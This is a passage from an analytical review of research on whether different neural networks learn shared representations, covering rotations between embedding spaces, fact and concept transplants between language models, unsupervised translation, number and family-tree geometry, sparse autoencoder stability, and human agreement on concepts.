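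Nearly all these models had learned mainly from everyday photographs or text. The one image model trained on galaxies was neither more accurate nor more similar to the others than the trend predicted, which counts against the idea that models agree only when trained on the same kind of images. The objective mattered in one family, DINOv3, whose smaller models learn to imitate a large one. Among these imitators, larger models were more like the teacher and less like models outside the family, even though they predicted the physical quantities as well or better. Borrell and colleagues left this family out of their later tests, so the trends apply to only part of the full collection.

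Borrell and colleagues come closest to separating shared data from shared reality when they compare images with spectra. A spectrum records how much light a galaxy emits at each wavelength. The image models were not trained on spectra and, according to the text, the spectrum model was not trained on images. Even so, image models that predicted the physical quantities better also matched the spectrum model more closely in which galaxies they placed near each other. Borrell and colleagues argue that only physical content can explain this, because the two kinds of data share essentially no low-level statistics.

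That argument is slightly overstated. The colours in an image are the same light summed over three broad bands, so an image contains a coarse version of the spectrum, and much of the agreement could come from colour. Colour is a real property of a galaxy, but models can agree on it without sharing a representation of the galaxy's mass or history. The paper also lists the spectrum model's training as "contrastive". If that training matched spectra with images, the two sides of the comparison would not be independent.

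Borrell and colleagues found that in every model, the direction that predicted mass pointed partly the same way as the direction that predicted redshift. They trace this mainly to the limits of telescopes, which detect distant galaxies only if they are bright and therefore usually massive. A bias in the sample can thus look like a physical relationship. Written records of friendship have a similar bias, because people write more about friendships that end in betrayal or survive a war than about ones in which little happens. Models trained on these records could agree on a link between friendship and hardship that comes from what people record.

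### Shared data or shared reality

Agreement between language models is hard to interpret because the models are not independent. Their training sets include many of the same encyclopaedia articles, books and web pages, and developers often do not publish a full list. Some models also learn from the output of others. Usama and Chang cite Zeyu Li and colleagues (2025) for the claim that overlap in datasets and tasks is a cause of representational similarity.

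Removing duplicate documents would help less than one might expect. The work on months suggests that two collections with no sentences in common can produce the same geometry if they use words in the same patterns. Those patterns come partly from the world and partly from how people usually describe it, and in ordinary text the two vary together.

An experiment could separate the effect of social facts on the geometry from the effect of how stories describe them. The researchers would simulate a society in which a program decides who trusts, helps and betrays whom, and vary the facts and the descriptions independently. They would train each model from scratch on its own set of stories, with no episodes shared between models.

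| Social facts | Habits of description | If geometry follows the facts | If geometry follows the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | Models agree | Models agree |
| Same | Different | Models agree | Models differ |
| Different | Same | Models differ | Models agree |

Comparisons of existing language models mostly resemble the first row, where both explanations predict agreement. In the other two rows, their predictions differ. In the third, the stories from the two societies should match in how often each pair of words occurs together but differ in other ways, since no model could distinguish two societies whose texts were identical. For example, "Ana helped Ben after he betrayed her" and "Ana betrayed Ben after he helped her" use nearly the same words to report very different events.

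Tjandrasuwita and colleagues' artificial data are a template for this, because they specify exactly what two networks have in common. The experiment would have to repeat each row with several architectures, objectives and random starting points, and compare the trained models with untrained ones. The test stories should be new but of a familiar kind, to avoid the uninformative agreement that Edamadaka and colleagues found on unfamiliar molecules.

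A simulation would use the researchers' definition of friendship, so it could show what the geometry tracks but not whether real friendship has a universal definition. Researchers could test that by training models on writings from societies that had little contact with each other. Agreement between the models would be strong evidence for a universal definition, since shared documents or culture could not easily explain it. Disagreement would be harder to interpret, because the societies may have practised friendship differently.

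## Translating and transplanting representations between models

A similarity score shows only that two models' representations resemble each other. The models could arrange a thousand stories similarly and still base their answers on the small part of each vector where they differ. Williams, like Landau and Keren, therefore wants evidence that a model uses the structure researchers find in it.

A transplant provides some of that evidence. A researcher translates a vector from one model into the coordinates of another, substitutes it for the second model's own vector, and lets the computation continue. If the second model then behaves as it would have with its own vector, its later layers can use a representation that a different model computed.

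Successful translation between models is stronger evidence of shared geometry when the map is simple and is tested on items not used to fit it, because a flexible enough map can turn any set of vectors into any other. The simplest map in common use is a rotation with one change of scale.

### Fitting a rotation

The standard method, orthogonal Procrustes, starts from a list of items that both models have processed:

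1. Subtract each model's average vector, $\mu_A$ or $\mu_B$, from all its vectors. Write the results as the columns of two matrices, $Z_A$ and $Z_B$, with the items in the same order.
2. Compute $M = Z_B Z_A^\top$, which records how each coordinate in model B varies with each coordinate in model A.
3. Split $M$ into $U\Sigma V^\top$ by singular value decomposition. The columns of $U$ and $V$ are perpendicular directions in the two spaces, and $\Sigma$ lists how strongly each pair of directions varies together.
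4. Discard the strengths and keep $R = UV^\top$. Of all rotations and reflections, this one brings A's points closest to B's, measured by the sum of squared distances.
5. Set the scale $s$ to the ratio of the two overall spreads, $\lVert Z_B\rVert_F / \lVert Z_A\rVert_F$.

A new vector $z_A$ then translates to

$$\hat z_B = \mu_B + s\,R\,(z_A - \mu_A).$$

In the earlier example, model B is model A turned by 90 degrees and doubled, so we can check the answer. Fitting on friendship, kinship and rivalry gives

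$$M = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -\tfrac43\\ 4 & 0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & -1\\ 1 & 0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 4 & 0\\ 0 & \tfrac43\end{pmatrix}.$$

Dropping the strengths 4 and 4/3 leaves a rotation by 90 degrees. The spread in model B is twice that in model A, so the formula also scales by 2. It therefore moves trust, which was not used in the fit, from (1, ½) in model A to (−1, 2), its exact position in model B.

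Model C stretches one axis of A threefold, so no rotation fits exactly. The best fit does not rotate the points and multiplies all distances by about 2.65. It puts trust at (2.65, 0.77) instead of (3, 0.5). Despite this clear error, each of the four translated concepts is still closest to its own counterpart in C. A rotation with uniform scaling can therefore match every concept correctly even when distances differ considerably between the two models.

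### Transplanting facts

*Plato's Key* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses this map to move facts between 12 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. Suppose one model, the recipient, reads "The capital of Germany is". Its early and middle layers build a vector at "Germany", and its later layers use that vector as a key to look up the answer. The researchers take another model's vector at "France", rotate and scale it, and substitute it for the recipient's vector at "Germany". The swap succeeds if the recipient answers "Paris".

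They tested 20 pairings of donor and recipient on 8,800 facts, each linking a subject to an answer through one of 16 relations, such as capitals or authors. For each pairing, they fitted the map on fewer than 5,000 facts, used a second group to choose the layers and a third to measure success, with no subject in more than one group. The recipient gave the donor's answer in 34 to 46 per cent of swaps, depending on the pairing, with a median of 41 per cent. Random and shuffled rotations never succeeded in more than 2.2 per cent of swaps.

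When Cheng and colleagues swapped in the recipient model's own vector for "France", the model answered "Paris" only 55 per cent of the time, perhaps because other positions and layers already carried information about "Germany". That is the right ceiling for the translated vector, whose 41 per cent is about three-quarters as high.

For each pair of models, they used only facts that both could recall unaided. This is reasonable, since if the recipient has never learned the capital of France, its answer cannot show whether it recognised France. The 41 per cent therefore applies only to facts that both models know. They also tried facts that the recipient seemed to store but failed to recall. When given a rotated vector from another model, the recipient recalled 18 per cent of these.

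Cheng and colleagues compared the rotation with less restricted maps. Ridge regression, which fits any linear map but penalises large entries, did significantly better than the rotation in 1 pairing and worse in 11. Once they rescaled its output, it did better in 4 and worse in 3. Much of the rotation's advantage therefore came from giving the transplanted vector the right length. Rotating whitened vectors, which also allows for uneven stretching between the two spaces, did better in 2 pairings and worse in 5, with no significant difference in the other 13. A rotation is good enough for this task, but the results don't show that the spaces differ *only* by a rotation. Model C illustrates how both can be true.

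The rotation retained a median of 74 per cent of its accuracy when it was limited to the 256 strongest directions of variation in each model, out of thousands. If most of what models share about a concept fits into 256 dimensions, 257 anchors would be enough to locate the concept by its distances from them. Translating from model A to B and then from B to C retained a median of 99 per cent of the accuracy of a direct rotation from A to C.

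### Transplanting words, and crossing to images

Capitals and authors have one right answer that a researcher can check. Single words have no such answer, but they do have an effect on what a model writes next. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, define a word's vector by that effect. For a word $t$ and a layer $\ell$ they compute

$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t,$$

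where $u_t$ is the word's vector in the last layer, and $J_\ell$ is the average effect that a small change at layer $\ell$ has on the last layer. The result is the direction at layer $\ell$ that most increases the model's tendency to produce the word, there or later in the text.

They fitted a rotation between pairs of language models on 6,000 words and tested it on 300 others with different stems. Adding a word's rotated vector to the second model made that model favour the word, with 92 per cent of the effect of the best unrestricted linear map. That figure compares two translations, so it doesn't measure how close either comes to the second model's own vector. A model's outputs don't determine the angles between these vectors, so a rotation was not guaranteed to work.

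Much of the agreement between word vectors seems to come from the models' vocabularies. Across families of language models, the vectors $v_t$ in late layers had an average CKA of 0.78. The last-layer vectors $u_t$ alone had 0.64, without any of the computation in between.

The same method works between text and images. Murphy and Brostow took the difference between "elephant" and "dog" in a language model trained only on text and rotated it into a model that answers questions about pictures. When they added it to the representation of a photograph of a dog, the model identified the animal as an elephant. That model had learned from images paired with text, which could explain the match, so they also tested 19 image classifiers trained without text. They fitted a rotation on just under 600 of the classifiers' 1,000 category names, leaving out close relatives of the 120 test categories. A language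 model's vector for a test category then raised the classifier's score for that category above almost all others. Vectors from the classifiers also steered language models.

This is some of the best evidence that representations from different kinds of data are interchangeable. It is still open to the objection that models learn a human way of sorting the world, because people chose the 1,000 categories and labelled the photographs. It also covers only things that can be photographed.

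### Translation without paired examples

All these maps require a list of which items in one model correspond to which in the other. If geometry alone fixes the correspondence, the list should be unnecessary. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes this as the "Strong Platonic Representation Hypothesis". According to the hypothesis, networks with the same objective and the same kind of data, but different architectures and training sets, converge on spaces so similar that one can learn to translate between them without matched pairs. This claim is stronger than the conjecture of Huh and colleagues but narrower, since theirs also covers different objectives and kinds of data.

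Jha and colleagues worked with text embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and place texts with similar meanings close together. Their method, vec2vec, receives a million vectors from one model and a million from another, computed from different texts. It trains a network to translate in both directions through a shared space, with several requirements:

- A second network, trained to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail to do so.
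- A vector translated into the other space and back should return to where it started.
- Inner products between vectors should survive the translation.

To test the result, they translated the vector of a new text and checked whether the nearest vector in the other model belonged to the same text. This test was trivial for some pairs of models, because three of the five main models descend from the same earlier network, BERT. Between those three, the right text came first at least 99 per cent of the time without translation. The table therefore covers only pairs with different ancestors, for which the right text never came first without translation.

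| Models | Texts | Candidates | Lowest accuracy | Highest accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text models | Questions and Wikipedia passages | 8,192 | 82% | 100% |
| Text models | Tweets | 800 | 53% | 100% |
| Text models | Medical records | 8,192 | 1% | 60% |
| A text model and CLIP | Questions and Wikipedia passages | 8,192 | 0% | 72% |

The first row is remarkable because the method had no information about which texts matched. The drop on medical records resembles what Koepke and colleagues found in larger collections of images. The translated vectors were still fairly close to their targets, but so were the vectors of many other records, and the translation couldn't distinguish between them. With CLIP, which was trained on images as well as text, some pairs did well and others were near chance. Training was also unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best run.

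Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, repeated the main experiment with a much simpler method. It sorts each model's vectors into 20 clusters and looks for the pairing of clusters that makes the two tables of cosines agree best. Lässig used the same kind of search on ten neurons, but 20 clusters can be paired in about $2.4\times10^{18}$ ways, so Dar's search is approximate and combines 30 attempts. The method uses the paired clusters as anchors to find rough matches between individual texts. It then fits a rotation by Procrustes and improves it by matching and fitting again.

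On the same five models, the method ranked the right text first between 96 and 100 per cent of the time. On two translations where vec2vec had scored 82 and 84 per cent, it scored 96 and 98. It needed 60,000 texts instead of two million, and less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor instead of days on a specialised one. For one pair of models, it often found a poor solution until Dar raised the number of clusters to 30, and even then it sometimes got only about 90 per cent right. The final map is an average of several rotations, so it is only approximately a rotation. Still, the success of such a simple method suggests that vec2vec had difficulty with these models because of its training, not because the spaces are related in a complex way. This result does not explain why CLIP and medical records were so much harder.

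Neither method uses paired examples, but both benefit from how the texts were chosen and how the models were trained. Both drew the two sets of texts from one collection, so a cluster about football in one model had a counterpart in the other. If one model had received sports reports and the other recipes, there would have been no correct pairing to find. The models are also trained to arrange texts by meaning. Models that predict the next token are trained to do this less directly, and Balestriero and LeCun's search without pairs was unreliable for such a model.

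Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match!*, attempted blind matching between images and text. Let $X_{ij}$ be the similarity of items $i$ and $j$ in a vision model, and $Y$ the corresponding table in a language model, with its items in unknown order. They look for the order

$$\pi^* = \arg\min_\pi \sum_{i,j} l\big(X_{ij},\, Y_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}\big),$$

where $l$ measures the mismatch between two entries. Orders with less total mismatch tend to pair more images with the right words. The problem grows so quickly that the method suits only small sets of categories, since 100 items already have about $10^{158}$ possible orders. Small sets also make the task easier, because a few categories such as ships, horses and frogs lie far apart in any sensible space. Schnaus and colleagues add in a footnote that their results also hold for vision and language networks with random weights.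 If so, some of the structure that the matching relies on exists before training.

The strong hypothesis may hold for people too. *Platonic Representations in the Human Brain* (2026) learned a separate representation space for each person from brain scans taken while they looked at photographs. Rotations found without paired samples could translate between those spaces. The result covers only vision, and two people's visual systems have much more in common than two neural networks from different laboratories do.

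### Moving abstract concepts

In *Cross-model Transferability among Large Language Models on the Platonic Representations of Concepts*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2025) moved concept vectors between three chat models, Llama 2, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2, each with seven or eight billion parameters. Four of the eleven concepts they tested are abstract in a similar way to friendship: fairness, harmfulness, happiness and fear. The other seven describe how an AI system behaves: coordination with other AIs, corrigibility (accepting correction by people), hallucination, preference for short-term reward, survival instinct, sycophancy and refusal.

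They found each concept's vector by comparing contrasting examples in one model, multiplied it by a matrix $T$ and added the result to the activations of another model. The matrix is an unrestricted linear map, fitted by least squares to representations of the same texts in both models. In most cases the transferred vector worked about as well as the second model's own vector. For example, Llama 2 favoured the corrigible answer with a probability of 64 per cent without a vector, 91.2 per cent with its own and 91.4 per cent with the one transferred from Qwen2.

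That near-equality may follow from the method. In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues fitted $T$ on the very examples that define the concept. Let the rows of $\Lambda_s$ and $\Lambda_t$ be the source and target models' vectors for those examples. A difference of averages is a weighted sum of rows, so $v_s = c^\top\Lambda_s$ for some list of weights $c$. If the fit is exact, then

$$v_s T = c^\top \Lambda_s T = c^\top \Lambda_t = v_t,$$

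and the "transferred" vector is simply the target's own. As with the linear matches that Kornblith and colleagues criticised, an exact fit is almost guaranteed when there are fewer examples than dimensions. The vectors for happiness, fear, harmfulness and fairness come from a slightly different recipe, for which this holds only roughly.

Huang and colleagues also ran a better test, in which they fitted $T$ on examples of a different concept. The table shows their results averaged over the three target models and, for transferred vectors, over all six source-target pairs.

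| Concept and measure | No vector | Target's own vector | Transferred, map fitted on the same concept | Transferred, map fitted on other concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness, score out of 10 | 5.0 | 8.1 | 8.4 | 6.3 |
| Fear, score out of 10 | 4.6 | 7.6 | 8.4 | 5.0 |
| Harmfulness, share of outputs | 1% | 95% | 94% | 51% |
| Fairness, rate of gendered terms (lower is fairer) | 78% | 47% | 51% | 42% |

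With a map fitted on other concepts, fear hardly transferred, happiness kept less than half of its effect, and harmfulness kept about half. Fairness transferred best, but its measure is a count of words like "women" and "female" in the output, so a vector that merely disrupted the text could also lower the count. Corrigibility transferred well. With such maps, the probability in Llama 2 rose from 64 per cent to 74 per cent with the vector from Qwen2 and to 84 per cent with the vector from Llama 3.1.

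The evidence from Huang and colleagues supports the claim that a linear map between two models, fitted on one concept, carries some of the effect of another. This is weaker than their conclusion that different concepts share one linear transformation. Under the invariance requirement for a universal definition, the same transformation must work for every concept, and it worked poorly for happiness and fear. A small set of examples about one concept may be too narrow to determine the whole map. Fitting $T$ on thousands of varied texts that mention neither emotion would show whether the poor result comes from the examples or from the models.

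### When transplants fail

*Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (Cárdenas Piepereit, 2026) found much less transfer. It tested three models that read text from left to right (Qwen2-0.5B, Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B) and one, FLAN-T5, whose encoder reads in both directions. For each pair tested, a small neural network learned to translate one model's middle-layer vector for a question into the other's. Among 20 test questions, the translated vector was nearest to the correct one 45 to 50 per cent of the time for pairs of left-to-right models, but only 5 per cent of the time, the rate expected by chance, for Qwen2 and FLAN-T5.

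Cárdenas Piepereit then inserted the translated vectors while the target model was writing an answer, and checked whether its text was closest to the original question. This happened in 7 of 30 trials from Qwen2 to Phi-3, and never when the inserted vector came from a different question. With Mistral as the target, none of 30 trials from either source succeeded, although the translated vectors had matched Mistral's own as well as they had matched Phi-3's. A good match therefore didn't guarantee that the target could use the vectors.

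Cárdenas Piepereit attributes the difference to architecture, but the test cannot establish this, because all three models are of the same broad type and also differ in size, training and precision. The 30 trials consist of ten questions repeated three times. Cheng and colleagues also transplanted vectors from a Llama model into Mistral-7B and succeeded in 34 per cent of swaps, so Mistral can use another model's representations under some conditions. Their transplant was less demanding than Cárdenas Piepereit's, which used a single vector to convey a whole question. They replaced only the vector for one name in a sentence, and the receiving model processed the rest of the sentence itself.

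Even in the successful transplants, the output only loosely matched the original prompt. The vector for "What is the square of 9?" led Phi-3 to write about the area of a triangle, and one for a question about bicycle wheels led to a passage about animals' legs. Cárdenas Piepereit describes this as transferring the vehicle of a representation, the pattern that carries it, without its content. A friendship vector transferred this way might produce text about people getting on with each other, which would fit kinship or camaraderie just as well.

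The same study looked at how each model arranges words, using 12 pairs of related words and 12 pairs of synonyms that look nothing alike. Related words were reliably closer than chance at every tested layer in Qwen2 and Mistral. In the other two models, the effect appeared only at some layers or fell just short of significance, although the paper's discussion counts three models as showing it. Synonyms were reliably close only in Mistral. If this holds up with more words, nearness in many models would reflect which words occur together more than which words mean the same. "Friendship" could then sit closer to "trust" than to "amity". The evidence is only suggestive, because the study used few pairs and mostly small models. AI agents also ran the experiments and analysed the results, so an independent repetition would be especially useful.

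### From pairwise maps to a common description

A fitted map between two models has the same limitation as a bilingual dictionary, which shows that two languages have words for many of the same things but defines each word only by a word in the other language. The map shows where model A's friendship vector belongs in model B, but someone who had neither model would learn nothing about friendship from it. The "universal" space in vec2vec has a similar limitation, because each run learns a new space for a single pair of models.

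The chaining result goes further than this. Suppose that every model's centred vectors, after a change of scale, are a rotated copy of one arrangement $H$, so that $Z_A = Q_A H$, $Z_B = Q_B H$ and $Z_C = Q_C H$. The rotation from A to B is then $Q_B Q_A^\top$, and a translation through B gives

$$\big(Q_C Q_B^\top\big)\big(Q_B Q_A^\top\big) = Q_C Q_A^\top,$$

which is the direct rotation from A to C. Chains that lose almost nothing, as in *Plato’s Key*, are what we would expect if such an arrangement existed, at least for facts about countries and authors.

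Writing $H$ down still requires coordinates, and any rotated copy of it would serve equally well. The easiest choice is to let $H$ be model A, in which case the common space is just model A's space. The table $H^\top H$ of inner products between concepts doesn't depend on the choice. A description of friendship that belongs to no particular model would be friendship's row in that table, with enough of the other rows to identify it.

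Successful translation doesn't show that models share such a row. The rotation from model A to model C matched all four concepts correctly, even though the rows differ because C stretches one axis and A does not. To test for a shared row directly, researchers would compute friendship's row from one group of models, then search a model outside the group for the vector whose relations to other vectors best fit that row, using no labels or fitted map. They would then check whether that vector stands for friendship or for something close to it, such as companionship. Dar's cluster matching comes closest to this test, but it uses 20 or 30 broad themes and has to be redone for every pair of models.

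## What is shared about individual concepts, concrete and abstract

The scores described so far mostly average over hundreds or thousands of items, but a few researchers have examined concepts one at a time. They have learned the most about numbers and family trees, where people knew the right structure before looking inside a model.

### Numbers

Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, examined the starting vectors that language models assign to the numbers from 0 to 999. They looked for regular patterns with a Fourier transform, which breaks a sequence into waves. If $x_n$ is the vector for the number $n$, the strength of a wave that repeats every $T$ numbers is the squared length of

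$$F_{1/T} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{1000}}\sum_{n=0}^{999} x_n\, e^{-2\pi i n/T}.$$

Spikes at periods of 2, 5 and 10 appeared in every tested model that had learned from ordinary text, including transformers, several other architectures and simple word embeddings. Replacing each number's vector with a count of how often that number occurs in the training text produces the same spikes, so a model needs to learn very little to have them.

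A stricter test is whether a linear probe can predict, from a number's vector, the number's last digit or whether it is odd or even. Fu and colleagues trained several models of about 300 million parameters on the same text and scored the probes from 0 (guessing) to 100 (perfect).

| Model | Odd or even | Last digit |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 96 | 85 |
| Gated DeltaNet, a recent recurrent network | 95 | 78 |
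| LSTM, an older recurrent network | about 0 | about 0 |

The LSTM failed even though its spike at period 10 was larger than the transformer's. An example with one coordinate shows how this can happen. Suppose the even numbers 0, 2, 4 and so on lie at 0, 10, 20 and so on, and each odd number lies one unit above the even number before it. Odd numbers are then one unit higher on average, which produces a spike at period 2. But the two groups alternate along the line, so the best single cut-off classifies only 501 of the 1,000 numbers correctly. If the steps between even numbers shrink from 10 to 0.001, the spike stays the same size and a cut-off at ¾ separates the groups perfectly. Fu and colleagues prove that a spike is necessary but not sufficient for a probe to succeed.

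They also altered the training text to see what the transformer needed. The score for the last digit fell from 85 to 29 when they replaced the numbers in each text with those from another text, and to chance when they drew every number at random. The spikes remained after both changes. Adding residual connections, which keep a running sum as transformers do, allowed the LSTM to pass the stricter test too. Models in current use, with up to 671 billion parameters, pass it almost perfectly.

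Even this shared geometric structure depends partly on a human convention, the base in which numbers are written. Fu and colleagues trained transformers only on addition, with the numbers written in different bases. Probes could recover remainders after division by 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and by 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16 they did no better than chance.

### Lines of descent

Baek, Li and Tegmark (2024), in *Generalization from Starvation*, trained small networks to predict whether one member of a family descends from another. The networks could represent each person as any point in a plane, and they often learned a cone embedding, in which all of a person's descendants lie inside a wedge that starts at that person's point.

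In the simplest version, a descendant has a lower value than its ancestors on both coordinates. Put a grandmother at (3, 3), her daughter at (2, 1), her son at (1, 2) and the daughter's child at (1.5, 0.5). The child is lower than its mother and grandmother on both coordinates but higher than its uncle on the first, so the rule correctly excludes it from the uncle's descendants. The rule also guarantees that a person's descendants include their children's descendants, so the network doesn't have to learn each case separately.

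The researchers trained networks from 200 random initializations for each of three families. They tested whether a hand-written version of the rule worked on the points after a linear or nearly linear change of coordinates.

| Family | Networks that learned every training example | Of these, networks that the rule read with at least 99% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Kennedy | 123 | 57 |
| Nehru–Gandhi | 199 | 171 |
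| Rothschild | 190 | 124 |

The cone is common but not inevitable, since the rule failed on more than half of the successful Kennedy networks. Some of those networks may still contain a cone that is too distorted for the change of coordinates to straighten. Stretching either axis unevenly doesn't change the rule's answers as long as everyone stays in the same order, so descent doesn't determine how far apart a mother and child should be.

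In *Investigating Representation Universality*, a later version of the work, Baek, Li and Tegmark looked for the same structure in five large language models, which answered questions about a family tree described in the prompt. Using a probe, they found a tree-like subspace in the activations. They then replaced activations with ones from other runs and confirmed that the subspace affects the answers, which is the kind of evidence of use that Williams asks for. However, they caution that nobody knows what the correct representation of a graph in a language model would be.

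Numbers and descent are the easy cases because a researcher can write down rules in advance that determine the correct answer for every pair of numbers or people and suggest what shape to look for. Friendship has no such rules. If Ana is Ben's friend and Ben is Cleo's, Ana may never have met Cleo, and people disagree about whether friendship has to be mutual. If two models represented friendship with different shapes, researchers would have no independent way to tell which was wrong.

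### How context moves a concept

For concepts without known rules, one can still ask whether different models treat them alike. Hu and colleagues, who treat a concept as a cloud of points that shifts with context, did this with 23 language models from six families, ranging from 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. They measure the shifts by changing the prompt. For friendship, the neutral prompt would be "Thinking of the following concept: friendship." Five other prompts stress its category, its perceptual properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The displacement of a word $w$ under prompt $\tau$ is

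$$\phi(w,\tau) = r(w,\tau) - r(w,\tau_0),$$

where $r$ is the word's vector and $\tau_0$ is the neutral prompt.

Each word moves in its own way, so the researchers tested whether the pattern of movements in one model could predict movements in another. They set aside a fifth of about 1,000 words. For each of these words, they measured in the first model how similar its displacement was to that of every remaining word $w_j$. They used these cosines $s_j$ to combine the second model's displacements $\phi'$:

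$$\hat\phi'(w,\tau) = \frac{\sum_j s_j\,\phi'(w_j,\tau)}{\sum_j |s_j|}.$$

Suppose that in the first model friendship's displacement has a cosine of 0.8 with that of trust, 0.4 with that of kinship and −0.2 with that of rivalry. In the second model, trust moves by (1, 0), kinship by (0, 1) and rivalry by (−1, 0). The prediction for friendship in the second model is (1.0, 0.4) divided by 1.4, or about (0.71, 0.29). The calculation doesn't use the second model's vector for friendship, so the prediction could be wrong.

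Hu and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B as the first model and models from three other families as the second. The predictions matched both how far words moved and in which direction much better than predictions from shuffled similarities did. The result for direction held after they subtracted the average displacement, so a tendency of all words to move together does not fully explain it. This is good evidence that models share more than a fixed arrangement of words.

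The more capable models also moved words in more similar ways. Similarity to the largest model, measured by CKA, correlated at 0.78 with scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, but only at 0.31 with model size. On a second measure, the correlations were closer, at 0.81 and 0.67. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that more capable models may simply have better training data.

They also compared the positions of words within the same prompt. CKA between layers at the same relative depth was above 0.7 for most of the model pairs they show. It was lower when they scrambled which words appeared in which prompts, and when they compared language models with word embeddings. They conclude that models share more than co-occurrence statistics. The comparison with word embeddings is weak support for this, because word embeddings are cruder models of those statistics and would probably score lower even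 if the language models shared only those statistics.

#### Concrete and abstract words

Abstract words tend to shift in more varied directions, but the tendency is modest. Hu and colleagues used human ratings of concreteness and found, across four models, rank correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between a word's concreteness and how far its direction of movement departed from the average. Words with many close neighbours in meaning also moved shorter distances, with correlations of −0.22 to −0.32. On these trends, an abstract word with many near-synonyms, such as "friendship", should move a relatively short distance in a relatively unusual direction. But correlations of this size explain at most about a sixth of the variation between words, so they are of little use for predicting how any single word moves.

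The evidence does not show whether representations of abstract concepts differ more between models than those of concrete concepts. A word could move in an unusual direction that is the same in every model. Hu and colleagues report how well their predictions worked on average, but not separately for abstract and concrete words. Comparing the two groups would be the most useful addition to their study.

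### Features that change from run to run

All these studies start from a word or relation that the researchers chose. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that Bangachev and colleagues used to look for shared attributes, instead finds its own directions, or features, which researchers then try to interpret. It computes a list of feature strengths $f$ from an activation vector $x$ and uses the list to reconstruct the vector:

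$$f = \sigma(W_{\mathrm{enc}}\,x + b_{\mathrm{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ sets negative values to zero and, in some versions, all but the largest values too. Each column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training minimises the reconstruction error while keeping the number of active features small, through a penalty or a fixed limit. If the method found a model's true concepts, one could look for a friendship feature in every model and compare these features.

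Sparse autoencoders often fail to find the same features twice, even in one model. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They paired the features of two autoencoders as closely as possible, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner. Only 30 per cent of features were shared between autoencoders with 131,000 features trained on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent between autoencoders with about 33,000 features trained on the much smaller Pythia-160M. When they compared nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of an autoencoder's features still appeared in none of the others. Some of these features had clear interpretations, so they were not all noise.

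The features an autoencoder learns also depend on its size. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) explain that a small autoencoder might represent a blue square with one feature for blue and one for square. A larger one can use a single feature for blue squares, which lowers the sparsity penalty because fewer features are active. To find such combinations, they trained a second autoencoder on the feature directions of the first. It split a feature for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". A feature for friendship might likewise split into affection, equality and choice, while a larger autoencoder might have separate features for childhood friends and friends at work. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the size to suit the task, so the method alone does not determine what counts as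 one concept.

Newer results make this instability less damaging. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders, each with 16,384 features, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This figure is not directly comparable with those of Paulo and Belrose, because they studied other models and also required encoder directions to match. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features did less damage to the model's predictions than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Unstable features also tended to respond to spelling and punctuation. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of them, compared with 11 per cent of stable features. Stable features more often represented phrases and broader groups of meanings,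 so a feature for friendship would be more likely than most to recur.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features of different runs span much the same subspace. For example, three perpendicular directions can represent every point in a three-dimensional space, but another run might learn a different three, one of them midway between the first three. That direction has a cosine of only 0.58 with each of the first three, so it fails the 0.7 test, even though the first run can reproduce it exactly by combining its features. If friendship involves several such directions, the subspace may be the same in every run even though no single direction is. That would favour defining the concept as a region or subspace.

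### How far people agree

It is unreasonable to expect models to agree on a concept more precisely than people do, at least if the aim is to define the human concept. Durstewitz and Buehler (2026) measured human agreement on nine everyday concepts in *Concept Representations in Vector Space*. They asked 125 people to define each concept in 100 to 150 characters, converted the definitions into vectors with a text embedding model, and compared the vectors for every pair of people.

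The measure of sharedness is 1 if all definitions of a concept have the same vector and ½ if the vectors are perpendicular on average. It ranged from 0.787 for "plant" to 0.847 for "jacket", which corresponds to average cosines of about 0.57 and 0.69. Two people's definitions of "plant" were slightly less alike on average than one person's definition of "rose" and another's of "flower", which had an average cosine of 0.60. Broad concepts were less shared than narrower ones in the same group. The three social concepts ("game", "board game" and "chess") were not clearly less shared than the three natural ones.

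Durstewitz and Buehler also estimate that between 65 and 73 per cent of the variation in distances between people comes from some individuals being consistently farther from everyone else. They interpret this as evidence of stable personal concepts. But each person defined each concept only once, and the analysis compared that definition with everyone else's, so one oddly worded answer would look like a consistently unusual concept. Asking the same people again a month later would distinguish odd wording from a stable difference in the concept.

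In a further test, participants chose which of two descriptions of a concept was more typical, such as a tall oak in a forest or a small orchid in a pot for "plant". The embedding model predicted that each person would choose the description closer to their own definition, and it was right 63 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using another participant's definition, it was still right 60.6 per cent of the time. The model therefore captured something about how people use these concepts, but most of it was shared across participants.

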